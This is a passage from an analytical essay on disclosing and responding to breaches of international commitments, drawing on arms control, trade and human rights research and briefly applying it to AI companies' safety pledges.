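An accuser with incomplete evidence can make a narrower claim that it can defend without proving a breach. In 2007 Israel bombed a site in Syria that it believed to be a secret nuclear reactor, and IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in 2008. In June 2009 the agency's director general reported that Syria's information "does not adequately support its assertions about the nature of the site", according to Schulte's *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor*. Two months later he reported that Syria's lack of cooperation had "severely impeded" the investigation.

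### Five ways to disclose

An accuser can disclose what it knows in five ways, listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest to reverse:

1. Ask the party privately.
2. Inform a trusted body.
3. Tell selected states or firms.
4. Publish the finding without the evidence.
5. Publish the evidence.

A private question lets an honest party clear itself and lets a dishonest one stop without public embarrassment. The answer is also evidence of whether a breach occurred. Suppose that 90% of honest governments could give an explanation that survives checking, but only 30% of cheats could. If the chance of a breach after one warning is 47%, such an explanation lowers it to 23%, and failure to give one raises it to 86%. But the question also warns a cheat, which may then move the missiles, and its wording may reveal what the accuser has seen. The accuser should secure its evidence before asking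 and set a deadline for the reply.

A trusted body can compare an accuser's evidence with its own, and third parties are more likely to believe the body than an accuser with an interest in the outcome. But an accuser who shares evidence gives up some control over what happens next and risks a leak. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements, but sees dangers in it for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates. An inspectorate that seems to work for a few governments may lose the cooperation of the others.

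Telling only selected states or firms about a breach works best when a few of them could stop it, for example by refusing to sell the party what it needs. It works less well when many have to agree. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson point out in *Secrets in Global Governance* that the governments an accuser trusts with raw intelligence are rarely the only ones it has to persuade. The United States might show its evidence to Britain and Australia but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

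Publishing the finding without the evidence reaches everyone and protects the source, but it gives sceptics nothing to check. Carnegie and Carson quote the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks people who know nothing about the source may reasonably "suspect that they are being manipulated". An accuser with a long record of accurate charges may still persuade sceptics.

If the accuser publishes the evidence, audiences can judge it for themselves. In 1962 the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. They showed that Moscow had broken a pledge not to place offensive weapons in the Americas, and helped unite other governments in pressing it to withdraw the missiles. But the photographs also revealed a lot about American intelligence. According to an internal American memo of March 1963, the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

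Asking the party privately first keeps the accuser's other options open, because the accuser can still publish later but cannot withdraw what it has published. The accuser should skip steps if the breach is putting people in immediate danger, or if the party would use the warning to destroy evidence the accuser has not yet secured.

### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson call the problem with the Cuban photographs a *disclosure dilemma*. The accuser gains by proving the breach, but the target may learn from the proof how to avoid detection next time. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* gives examples of how targets adapt, such as replacing mobile phones with couriers or building nuclear facilities underground. Targets may also destroy evidence. *Briefly Noted*, a 2021 review of Carnegie and Carson's book in Ethics & International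 Affairs, reports that Bosnian Serbs destroyed mass graves after Germany released surveillance photographs of them.

Publishing the evidence raises p, the chance of detection and belief in the deterrence formula, for the present breach but may lower it for later ones. If the accuser lost a source and p fell from 80% to 40%, the expected loss in the missile example would fall from 130 to 65, which would be too little to deter the next breach.

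Trade secrets can also make it hard for companies, and the governments that defend them, to disprove an accusation. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry in breach of trade rules, and Canada withheld much of the information that could have helped its defence. In a shipbuilding dispute with the European Union, South Korea refused to disclose its firms' costs, saying that this would put them at a competitive disadvantage. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting trade secrets or hiding a breach.

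The dilemma does not arise if the target already knows the method, cannot practically change its behaviour, or would change it anyway. It also mostly disappears when the evidence comes from commercial satellites, which is one advantage of the open procedures that Patton and Podvig recommend.

### What happened when the inspectorate could keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it protects sensitive evidence and has a reputation for impartial, expert judgement. It receives the evidence in confidence, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. An inspectorate can also use a tip to decide where to send its inspectors, then publish what they find without revealing the source of the tip. The security doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber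 espionage to get into some of its systems, but the protections still kept out most others.

The IAEA provides a before-and-after test. Until the early 1990s, it mainly checked the nuclear activities its members reported. After the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, it began to accept members' intelligence about each other and became better able to protect it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection led states to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. For example, the agency used American intelligence to insist on visiting additional sites in Iran.

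The increase in sharing is easier to attribute to better protection than the fall in suspected facilities is. The Cold War ended at about the same time, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their weapons programmes, and from 1997 the agency asked its members to accept wider inspections. Any of these could have reduced the number of suspected facilities. Similar results at the World Trade Organization make a coincidence somewhat less likely. Carnegie and Carson report that after the organization improved its own protections, governments disclosed more commercially sensitive information, and trade grew in the sectors where such information is most common.

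Confidential sharing also gives the best-informed states influence over which breaches come to light. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state does. The review in Ethics & International Affairs notes that, as a result, the agency has examined American opponents such as Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan. The fact that an ally has not been accused is therefore weak evidence that it has complied.

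### How publicity can weaken a rule

Advocates of transparency usually argue that exposing a breach presses the violator to comply, deters others, and reassures compliant parties that nobody is secretly taking advantage of them. Studies of human rights typically find that public condemnation moves governments towards compliance. But Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity can also encourage further breaches.

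They call the first the *pessimism mechanism*. People often keep a rule partly because they believe almost everyone else does. Research on everything from juvenile gangs to tax payment has found that when violations are hard to observe, people underestimate how common they are and feel more pressure to comply. A government that learns of many breaches may conclude that others care less about the rule than it had thought. It then expects to lose less trust by breaking the rule itself, so it lowers its estimate of s, the share of cooperation that others would withdraw.

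The second is the *threat mechanism*. If a breach endangers another state, that state may break the rule to defend itself. Here publicity raises G, the gain from a breach, because weapons become more valuable to a government once it knows its neighbour has them.

Carnegie and Carson combine the two mechanisms in a model with three states. State A may break the rule. An enforcer can see whether it does, but State B knows only what the enforcer reveals. If the enforcer publishes the breach, A can either return to compliance and escape punishment, or carry on and suffer it. State B then decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer wants as few breaches as possible and pays a small price for concealing one, so its best choice is as follows:

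| | A would stop if exposed | A would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| B would respond with its own breach | Publish | Conceal |
| B would keep the rule anyway | Publish | Publish |

If A stops, B has no threat to respond to and no reason to think the rule is failing. If A carries on, publicity does not undo A's breach and may lead B to breach the rule too. Concealing the breach helps only if B would keep the rule while unsure whether A was complying. The model also assumes that the enforcer never accuses anyone falsely, so it applies only once the evidence is strong.

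Concealment becomes less effective if others expect it. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has cheated, and knows that the enforcer detects 80% of breaches. If the enforcer always publishes what it finds, its silence lowers B's estimate to about 2%. If B believes that the enforcer conceals half of what it finds, silence lowers the estimate only to about 6%. If B believes that the enforcer conceals everything, silence leaves the estimate at 10%. Carnegie and Carson warn that states in B's position may then break the rule in response to a breach that never happened.

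### Evidence from secret nuclear programmes

To test the model, Carnegie and Carson examined 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 onwards, the year in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature. The United States, as the enforcer, knew about all of them, and none of the governments had revealed its programme by a test or an announcement. From declassified documents, Carnegie and Carson judged whether American officials expected each government to give way under pressure, and whether they expected other states to seek nuclear weapons in response. They then compared these expectations with what Washington did:

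| What American officials expected | Programmes | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| The government would carry on, and others might well follow | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | Concealed its evidence |
| The government would carry on, but others probably wouldn't follow | Argentina, Brazil | Disclosed it |
| The government would give way | South Korea, Taiwan, North Korea, Libya, Algeria, Iraq after 1990 | Disclosed it |

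By 1969 US officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries such as India, Japan and Sweden would be more tempted to build their own weapons. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret. The New York Times reported on it the following year, but officials hoped that enough doubt would remain to restrain other states.

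Officials also thought Brazil would resist pressure, but they were less worried about the consequences. Argentina, the state most likely to respond, had been holding nuclear talks with Brazil since 1967, and neither country believed the other intended to build a bomb.

South Korea was much easier to influence because it depended on American trade, loans and military protection, which Washington could threaten to reduce. In 1976 it suspended its negotiations for a plant to extract plutonium, and then its whole weapons programme.

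All 13 cases fit the model, and the documents are good evidence that officials reasoned this way. In 1975, for example, CIA analysts argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, others would have only a suspicion to react to. The documents cannot show that the officials were right, because nobody knows what Egypt or Japan would have done if the United States had published its evidence about Israel. The United States may also have wanted to protect its friends, although Carnegie and Carson point out that neither Iraq nor India was an ally.

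The cases are also an imperfect guide to broken promises, because Iraq was the only one of the five governments whose programmes Washington concealed that belonged to the NPT at the time. The others defied a norm but had not promised under the treaty to forgo nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson also count any deliberate sharing of evidence as publicity, including private talks with another government. In the South Korean case, Washington quietly consulted potential suppliers and leaked information to newspapers but avoided official public criticism. The case therefore supports disclosing a reversible breach to someone, but not necessarily publishing the proof.

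Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* offers statistical evidence on pessimism. It covers NPT members from 1968 to 2010, except the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. Kaplow compared whether each member had a weapons programme in a given year with the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. An increase of one violator was associated with roughly double the odds that a member had a programme, after controlling for influences such as wealth, recent wars and alliances with nuclear powers.

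This association appeared only after about a quarter of members had accepted full inspections. Kaplow expected this, because a record with few known breaches is not reassuring if nobody could have detected a breach. He found less support for the threat mechanism, since members whose rivals had or were seeking nuclear weapons were not significantly more likely to have a programme.

Kaplow's figures do not directly measure the effect of publicity. He counts violators with hindsight, including Syria from 2001, although its programme came to light only in 2007. A regional crisis could also lead several states to start programmes at about the same time without any of them reacting to the treaty's record.

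### When to publish

The two arguments about publicity apply in different circumstances:

| | Publicity is more likely to strengthen the rule | Publicity is more likely to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Can pressure reverse the breach? | Yes | No |
| Does the breach harm others who keep the rule? | Hardly, as with most human rights violations | Yes, as with secret weapons |
| What do others already believe? | They know about the breach or expect such breaches | They think almost everyone complies |
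| How established is the rule? | It has lasted for decades | It is new and could easily fail |

In the model, the enforcer conceals a breach only if it cannot reverse the breach and others would respond with breaches of their own. It must also expect the secret to last, because an enforcer caught hiding a breach will face criticism and find it harder to reassure anyone later.

Safety pledges by AI companies are new, and a company that skips a promised test can release its model sooner than competitors that run it. News of a breach might therefore tempt competitors to skip their own tests. But most such breaches can be at least partly reversed, because the company can still run the test and restrict the model if the model fails. An accuser can make imitation less likely by privately giving the company a short deadline to do this, then publishing both the breach and the remedy.

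Whoever publishes a breach can also report how many companies kept the pledge. If 15 of 16 companies ran the promised test on time, a report that names only the sixteenth may leave readers thinking that such pledges are worthless. Kaplow found that as the number of violators fell, the others complied better, so it is also worth publishing that 15 companies complied.

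## Exposing a rival and exposing a partner

Publicly exposing a breach usually harms the guilty party less when the accuser is a rival. If Britain broke a promise to the United States and the US government published the proof, Britain would have to worry about losing shared intelligence, trade and joint weapons projects. A government that hides missiles from its main adversary has no such projects with that adversary to lose. Yet most arms-control accusations are between rivals, because rivals have the strongest reasons to watch each other.

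Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, examines the difference between exposing a rival and exposing a partner in her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023). Her subject is human rights, where governments often condemn each other publicly in the hope that embarrassment will improve their conduct.

### What rivalry changes

Keen's (2025) review of Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* describes three problems Terman sees in shaming an adversary. The accuser may lack leverage, it may lack credibility, and the accused government may use the criticism to win support at home. Each problem affects a different term in the formula for deterrence.

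When critics lack leverage, V is low, because V is the yearly value of the cooperation they could withdraw. In the missile example, the government risked losing cooperation worth 20 a year, and its expected loss was 130. If its only audience were a rival whose cooperation was worth 2 a year, the expected loss would be 13. Terman told UChicago News that states rely on each other for security, trade, status and recognition. A state that supplies these things can reduce them, so the accused has a reason to take its criticism seriously even if it makes no threat.

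A lack of credibility lowers p, the chance that others detect the breach and believe the evidence. A government may gain from damaging a rival's reputation whether or not the charge is true, but it puts its own interests at risk when it accuses a partner. After the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, for example, Saudi Arabia threatened economic retaliation for American criticism, as Terman recalls in an essay for Public Seminar.

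Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that a government has broken its promise. Its rival would accuse it in 90% of cases where it had cheated and 40% of cases where it had not, so an accusation from the rival raises their estimate only to 20%. A partner would accuse it in 30% of cases where it had cheated but only 1% of cases where it had not, so an accusation from the partner raises their estimate to 77%. The rival's silence is better evidence of innocence than the partner's, because it lowers the estimate to about 2%, while the partner's silence lowers it to about 7%.

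Observers have less need to consider the accuser's motives if they can check the evidence themselves. When the evidence is secret, they may suspect that the accuser wants to weaken an opponent or impress its own voters. The American experiments in *How does shaming human rights violators abroad shape attitudes at home* suggest that the suspicion about voters is reasonable, since governments can improve their image at home by condemning others. Companies that accuse their competitors may face similar suspicion.

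Defiance can also raise G, the gain from the breach. According to Terman, people tend to resent foreign criticism of their country and reward leaders who resist it. One of her examples is a Ugandan bill against homosexuality, first proposed in 2009, which in some versions carried the death penalty. Western governments condemned it and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of national sovereignty, and politicians supported it to benefit from that sentiment. Terman believes President Museveni wanted a more moderate outcome. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda, whom Keen quotes from the book, called President Obama's public threat "the very reason" Museveni signed the bill in 2014.

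It is hard to know whether Museveni would have signed it anyway. Uganda also fits the theory imperfectly, because it was not a rival of the Western governments and its dependence on their aid gave them leverage. The case suggests that leverage can fail when people at home would see compliance as surrender to foreign pressure.

Governments often shame rivals even though it works badly. Terman argues that many of them don't expect to change the rival's behaviour. They may want to show their own citizens that they care about human rights, or to damage the rival's standing. If they want to damage its standing, they can even benefit when the rival responds with worse abuses, because these seem to justify the condemnation. Criticising a partner is risky, so governments usually do it only if they care strongly about the issue. As a result, shaming is most common where it is least likely to work,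 which Terman calls the "politicization paradox".

### A test with 41,066 recommendations

In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) tested the theory on the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations members examine each other's human rights records. Each state reports on itself, and other governments then make recommendations. The state must say publicly which ones it accepts, and its next review covers what it did about them. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, starting in 2008.

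A simple count of accepted requests would be a misleading test of whether governments are more likely to accept requests from friends, because friends ask for less. During Tunisia's review in 2008, for instance, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it on its record. France, its former colonial ruler and a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and free speech.

Terman and Voeten therefore compared recommendations of similar severity on similar subjects, using three levels of severity. States accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations, which offered praise or asked for very little, 84% of those asking for some general action, and 56% of those demanding a change in behaviour. The comparison also controlled for the year, the region, the two countries' human rights records and any lasting tendency of a country to make or accept recommendations.

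The main measure of friendship was how similarly two states voted in the UN General Assembly. The table shows how each kind of relationship changed the chance of acceptance when Terman and Voeten considered them all together:

| Critic's relationship to the state under review | All recommendations | Strongest demands only |
|---|---|---|
| More similar UN voting, by one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between countries) | 6 points higher | 8 points higher |
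| Supplies it with arms | 5 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Has a formal military alliance with it | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gives a larger share of its aid | Higher in some versions of the analysis | No clear difference |

An increase of 8 points would raise acceptance of the strongest demands from 56% to about 64%. This is a useful advantage, but the content of a demand matters more than its source. A demand for a change in behaviour was 28 points less likely to succeed than the mildest kind of recommendation. Alliances did make a difference of about 3 points when Terman and Voeten left voting out of the analysis, but allies tend to vote alike, so the effects of alliances and voting are difficult to separate.

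The study may overstate the advantage of friends, because its three levels of severity and eight subjects leave a lot of variation within each category. A request to ratify a treaty and a request to release every political prisoner might both count as demands for change, and a friend may choose the easier one. But military allies made 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity, so Terman and Voeten had plenty of cases to compare.

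Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out. An earlier study found that governments had at least partly implemented 48% of the recommendations they accepted within two and a half years, compared with 19% of those they did not accept. Acceptance therefore seems to make implementation more likely, although governments probably also accept recommendations they already intend to carry out.

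### From human rights to security

Terman and Voeten measured whether the criticised government gave way, whereas a reputational sanction depends on whether others trust it less. A rival can reject an accusation completely and still lose a contract or a treaty because other governments believed the accusation. The human rights evidence is therefore a better guide to whether a rival will admit and correct a breach of an arms-control commitment than to how much the breach will harm it.

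There are other reasons to expect exposure to matter more in security. Hidden missiles may threaten foreign states, whereas a government that imprisons its critics does them little direct harm, so they can condemn it and then forget the matter. Governments also rarely revealed new facts in the human rights reviews, but other states may learn something new from a satellite photograph of an occupied silo. And a government that made a voluntary commitment chose the rule itself, so it can't as easily complain that foreigners are imposing their values if the accuser quotes its own promise.

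But a rival may have more reason to resist, especially if it believes its survival depends on the missiles. The accuser's motives also matter more when the evidence is secret than when the abuses are well known.

The survey experiment in *Strategies of Contestation* covers alleged violations of rules on torture, trade and, in the security field, chemical weapons. It finds that governments can reduce the political damage from an accusation, and sometimes even benefit, depending on how they respond, but that their supporters' views on foreign policy limit which responses will work. A leader whose supporters favour arms control might therefore gain less from defiance than one whose supporters see all such agreements as a foreign trap.

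The finding about arms suppliers probably applies most directly to security. A government that needs spare parts for its aircraft has a reason to listen to the country that makes them, whatever the complaint is about.

### When others already expect the worst

A rival may also lose less because others trusted it less to begin with. Suppose there are two kinds of party. Reliable parties break such a promise 10% of the time, and unreliable ones break it 90% of the time. Observers cannot see which kind a party is, so they judge by what it does.

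Suppose observers think there is a 90% chance that a partner is reliable. Among 1,000 such partners, 900 would be reliable, and 90 of these would break the promise. The other 100 would be unreliable, and 90 of these would break it too. Half of the 180 that would break the promise are reliable, so a breach lowers the observers' belief that the partner is reliable from 90% to 50%.

Now suppose they think there is only a 20% chance that a rival is reliable. Of 1,000 such rivals, 20 reliable and 720 unreliable ones would break the promise. A breach therefore lowers that chance from 20% to about 3%, a drop of 17 percentage points, compared with 40 for the partner.

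The loss of cooperation may differ even more. If observers sign agreements only with parties that they think have at least a 60% chance of being reliable, the partner loses their agreements and the rival had none to lose. But this is how one audience sees the rival, and other states may think better of it:

| Belief that the party is reliable, before the breach | After the breach | Fall |
|---|---|---|
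| 95% | 68% | 27 points |
| 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 60% | 14% | 46 points |
| 20% | 3% | 17 points |

Exposure reduces trust most among observers who trusted the party fairly well but were not sure of it. An accuser that addresses its own public and allies will mostly reach people who already distrusted the rival, so it may achieve more by giving the evidence to undecided governments that trade with both sides.

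The table covers cases in which everyone believes a breach took place. Governments that think well of the rival will be harder to convince, and they may also be the most suspicious of the accuser. Independent confirmation is therefore most valuable for persuading these governments, as it would be with the American accusation that China broke the nuclear-test moratorium.

### How exposure can still cost a rival

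A rival that cooperates little with its accuser may still cooperate a lot with others. China's reaction to a ruling on the South China Sea shows both the weakness and the possible value of third parties. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled largely in favour of the Philippines and found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea. The ruling was legally binding, but China, which had refused to take part in the case, rejected it.

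The ruling produced little compliance. Owen and Guajardo (2026), in *10 Years After the Permanent Court of Arbitration Ruling*, conclude that China has shown "precious little regard" for it. However, Do (2026) argues in the National Maritime Foundation's *The South China Sea Award China Could Have Absorbed* that its defiance still harmed China. Beijing had always preferred to deal with each neighbour separately, but its outright rejection of the ruling made it easier for other governments to treat the dispute as a test of the law of the sea. A significant number have publicly called on China to respect the ruling.

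The harm this did to China is hard to estimate. A government can call for compliance and continue to trade with China as before. China's neighbours also had other reasons to oppose it, including confrontations between its ships and theirs. The case supports the claim that a breach can help unite a rival's opponents, but it is weak evidence that the prospect of their uniting would deter a breach.

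A rival's breach can also harm it by making others afraid of it. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* treats violations of international law as *focal points* for recognising security threats. A focal point is something conspicuous that allows people to coordinate without an agreement. In the economist Thomas Schelling's best-known example, two people must meet in New York but have not arranged a place. Both go to Grand Central Station because each expects the other to think of it.

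Neighbours of a dangerous state have a similar problem. Suppose several of them are considering a joint air defence. Joining costs each one 10, and the defence is worth 15 to each if the others join and nothing if they don't, so each will join only if it thinks the chance that the others will join is above two-thirds. All of them may privately suspect that the state has hidden missiles, but if each doubts that the others are worried enough to act, nobody joins. Public proof of a breach can change what they do even if each already knew about the missiles, because it can raise each one's estimate of that chance from, say, 50% to 80%.

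This may be the best argument for exposing a rival publicly, because telling each neighbour in private might not have the same effect. Public exposure works only if the breach looks like a sign of hostile intent and the neighbours have not already armed themselves as far as they can. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and in 2014 it seized Crimea. Finland and Sweden then worked more closely with NATO, but they applied to join only after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The scale of the attack seems to have mattered more to them than the broken promise.

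The same fear can also defeat the purpose of an accuser that wants fewer missiles in the region, because neighbours may respond by building their own. Carnegie and Carson identify this danger in publicising breaches that nobody can reverse.

### Citizens of the accused state

Citizens who object to their government's breach can punish it. *A WTO Ruling Matters* (Matsumura 2019) reports a survey experiment in which people were less supportive of their government's violation of trade rules when an international court had ruled against it. But a court is a more neutral accuser than a rival, and citizens may react differently when foreign governments join in the criticism.

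Earlier research suggested that naming and shaming can reduce public support for breaking international law. *Does shaming make non-compliance with international court rulings costlier?* (2025) examines whether this holds in China, where the government can defy a court and control much of what citizens hear about it. How citizens react probably depends on what they expected from the court and how the criticism reaches them.

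People may support arbitration without being willing to accept a loss. Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration* discusses two surveys from before the 2016 ruling. Most respondents favoured arbitration, but those in a 2013 survey were, on average, more than 91% certain of China's claims. In the other survey, about 60% expected China to win at least partially and only about 20% expected it to lose. People who supported arbitration because they thought China would win might well support their government when it rejected the result.

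Most experiments show foreign criticism to everyone in the sample, although many people would never read it in ordinary life. For *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three newspaper articles they would like to read. One reported American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, another covered the vaccination of foreign students, and the third was about monster films.

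About a third chose the American criticism, and 62% of them reported above-average nationalism, compared with 74% of the others. Gruffydd-Jones then gave each participant the criticism or the film article at random, regardless of their choice. The criticism was that China had hidden the outbreak and failed to control it.

Among those who had chosen to read the criticism, it had no significant effect. Among those who had preferred another article, it had these effects:

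| Attitude | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the central government | 3 points higher |
| Satisfaction with local government | 4.8 points higher |
| Belief that China is the best country in the world | 3.2 points higher |
| Belief that China is a democratic country | 5.2 points higher |
| Opinion of how the authorities handled COVID-19 | Almost no change |
| Support for independent inquiries into the initial response | 5 to 6 points higher |

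The criticism therefore produced a backlash, but only among people who probably would not have read it unless someone showed it to them. A government can create this backlash by publicising foreign criticism widely, or avoid it by censoring the news. An angry press conference by the accuser makes the criticism easier to publicise, because it gives state media something to broadcast.

The rise in support for inquiries is more encouraging. Respondents who became more satisfied with their government also became more willing to have it investigated, including by the United Nations. An accuser may therefore do better to ask for an inspection than to demand a confession. Support for inquiries also rose in both groups when Gruffydd-Jones divided respondents by whether they wanted to read the criticism at any point.

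These results come from one experiment about a pandemic, and people may react differently to evidence of a broken promise. The respondents were younger, better educated and more urban than the Chinese population. All of them had seen the critical headline, so the experiment measured only the added effect of reading the full article. Gruffydd-Jones notes that in other experiments foreign criticism sometimes turns citizens against their government's conduct, but that several recent studies, in countries from China to Israel, found a backlash. An accuser therefore should not count on a rival's citizens to punish the breach.

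### The price of exposing a partner

Exposing a partner is more likely to change its behaviour than exposing a rival, but it puts more of the accuser's interests at risk. In the late 1980s, Western governments were slow to criticise Sudan, a loose ally, during a severe famine. Keen, who studied the famine, believes that this reluctance did great harm and that public exposure eventually helped to end the famine. Sudan then moved closer to Middle Eastern states, and Western governments lost influence there that they have never recovered. Exposure worked, but it may have used up the leverage that made it effective.

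Defying criticism may also do a partner less harm than one might expect. *Does defiance work?* (2026) reports survey experiments on how Americans responded when the governments of Japan and China rejected human rights criticism. Defiance increased Americans' support for Japan but not for China. It also reduced their support for the people whose rights were in question. A government that publicly criticises an ally may therefore see its own voters side with the ally, which is another reason to begin with a private warning.

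Exposing partners has a long-term benefit, though, because each honest report about a partner makes later reports about rivals easier to believe. Observers have good reason to discount what an accuser says if it criticises only its rivals. In the earlier example, the rival accused 40% of honest governments, so its accusation raised the chance of a breach only to 20%. If it applied the same standard to everyone and reduced that figure to 5%, its accusation would raise the chance to 67%.

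Governments rarely have the discipline to expose rivals and partners alike. Conley Tyler (2026), in *The shamer's dilemma*, suggests that Australia could create an independent body to report every year on the human rights records of friends and adversaries. A similar body could report on compliance with arms-control or safety commitments. The government could then tell an offended partner that it does not control the reports, provided that is true.

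### Choosing the accuser and the audience

An accuser can sometimes avoid the weaknesses of accusing a rival by letting one of the rival's partners raise the matter. Conley Tyler reports an example from Terman's book in which South Africa agreed to sponsor a resolution about another African country because the resolution's sponsors expected it to have more effect than a European proposal. A partner's response can also do more damage. Suppose a rival receives cooperation worth 2 a year from its accuser and 12 a year from a partner. If the partner withdrew a quarter of its cooperation, the rival would lose 3 a year, compared with 2 if the accuser withdrew everything.

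The accuser first has to find a state that the rival would not want to disappoint, and then show it enough evidence to justify questioning the rival. But that state also has a partnership to protect, which is why many Muslim governments have refused to criticise China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. The partner may agree only to raise the matter privately, and may ask for less than the accuser wants. Terman finds that allies criticise each other "in less offensive, demanding, and sensationalist ways", which may partly explain why their criticism is effective.

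The accuser's own conduct matters too. Terman and Voeten found that governments were more likely to accept recommendations from states with better human rights records than their own. When Western governments criticised Sri Lanka's military campaign in 2009, the Sri Lankan government accused them of hypocrisy because of their "war on terror". An accuser that has broken the same promise should correct or admit the breach before someone else points it out.

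A government may sometimes want to condemn a breach even if the rival is certain to ignore it. Conley Tyler gives the example of genocide, where silence might suggest that other states no longer care about the rule. The same could be true of a widely supported arms-control commitment. The condemnation is then meant to reassure those who still comply, so it should focus on the rule and the evidence and leave out insults that the rival could use at home.

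| Condition | Situation | Suggested choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the audience? | Governments that have not made up their minds about the rival | Give them evidence that they can check, preferably with independent confirmation. |
| | The rival's citizens | Ask for an independent inquiry and avoid insulting the country. |
| | Only the accuser's own public and allies | Expect little pressure on the rival. Look for a wider audience before using up a secret source. |
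| What can the audience withhold? | Trade, arms, technology or votes that the rival needs | Brief those who control them first and ask what they would be willing to withhold. |
| | No cooperation, but it could strengthen its defences | Publish if the breach is a real threat and a regional arms race is unlikely. |
| | Nothing | Do not rely on reputation. Consider reciprocity or better protection. |
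| Who accuses? | A rival alone | Pass the evidence to a trusted inspectorate, or to a partner of the accused that is willing to raise it. |
| | A partner | Start privately, with a deadline. Keep a public accusation in reserve. |
| Does the accuser comply? | Yes, and it can prove it | Publish the proof together with the accusation. |
| | No, or nobody can tell | Correct the problem first, or let a party with a better record lead. |
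| What does the rival still want? | An agreement, a market or recognition | Say which steps would restore enough trust for it to get this. |
| | Nothing that others could refuse | Expect defiance. Publish only to warn those in danger or to support the rule. |

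## Acting after exposure and leaving a way back

Exposure seldom ends a breach by itself, so the other parties have to decide what to do next. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", and Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, found the question no easier to answer 45 years later. A response that hurts the violator may also destroy the restraint that everyone wanted from the promise.

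### Five responses

The mildest response is to demand correction while continuing to comply, which keeps the restraint in force on one side and lets the violator return to it. But this does the violator almost no harm, and if the accuser repeats the demand for years without consequences, others may learn that they can ignore such demands.

The accuser can instead suspend a matching concession. If a government has hidden 50 missiles that it promised to remove, its rival might keep 50 of its own until the hidden ones are gone. This supports the restraint as long as the suspension is limited and easy to reverse, but can destroy it if each side answers the other's last step with a larger one. Some breaches have no useful matching response. When the Soviet Union built an illegal radar for missile defence, the United States had no working defences to expand, because it had shut its only site in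 1976.

A third possibility is to withhold something the violator wants, such as a new agreement. This leaves the old promise in force and gives the violator a reason to keep it again. But the accuser usually wants the new agreement too, so it will be tempted to give way first.

Sanctions add a material loss to the reputational one. They help uphold the commitment if the accuser will lift them once the violator corrects the breach, but a violator that expects them to continue anyway has no reason to comply. Chayes doubts that sanctions achieve much against a determined government. She points out that those on Iraq in the 1990s hurt the population, were partly evaded, and were hard to sustain.

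Finally, the accuser can leave the arrangement. It then no longer has to follow a rule that the violator ignores, but the violator is also released, and nobody can accuse it of a breach again. Leaving makes sense if the accuser no longer gains from the restraint. It punishes the violator only if the violator wanted the arrangement to survive.

Three cases show how these responses work. The first two concern treaties, which gave the accuser an agreed legal text and a forum for complaints. Only the third concerns a voluntary commitment.

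| | Krasnoyarsk radar | INF missile | Commercial cyber-espionage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | US–China pledge, 2015 |
| Evidence | Satellite images of a building too big to hide | Secret intelligence about flight tests | Indictments and security firms' records of intrusions |
| Accuser | United States | United States, later with NATO's support | United States, later with several allies |
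| Costs added | Delay to new arms treaties | Diplomatic, military and economic measures, then the end of American restraint | Criminal charges and a threat of sanctions, later tariffs |
| Outcome | Admission and dismantling | Denial and the end of the treaty | Fewer detected intrusions, then a new charge of theft |

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Since the large radars for such a defence take years to build, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In July 1983 American intelligence found an early-warning radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space, but a radar for that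 purpose would have pointed upwards.

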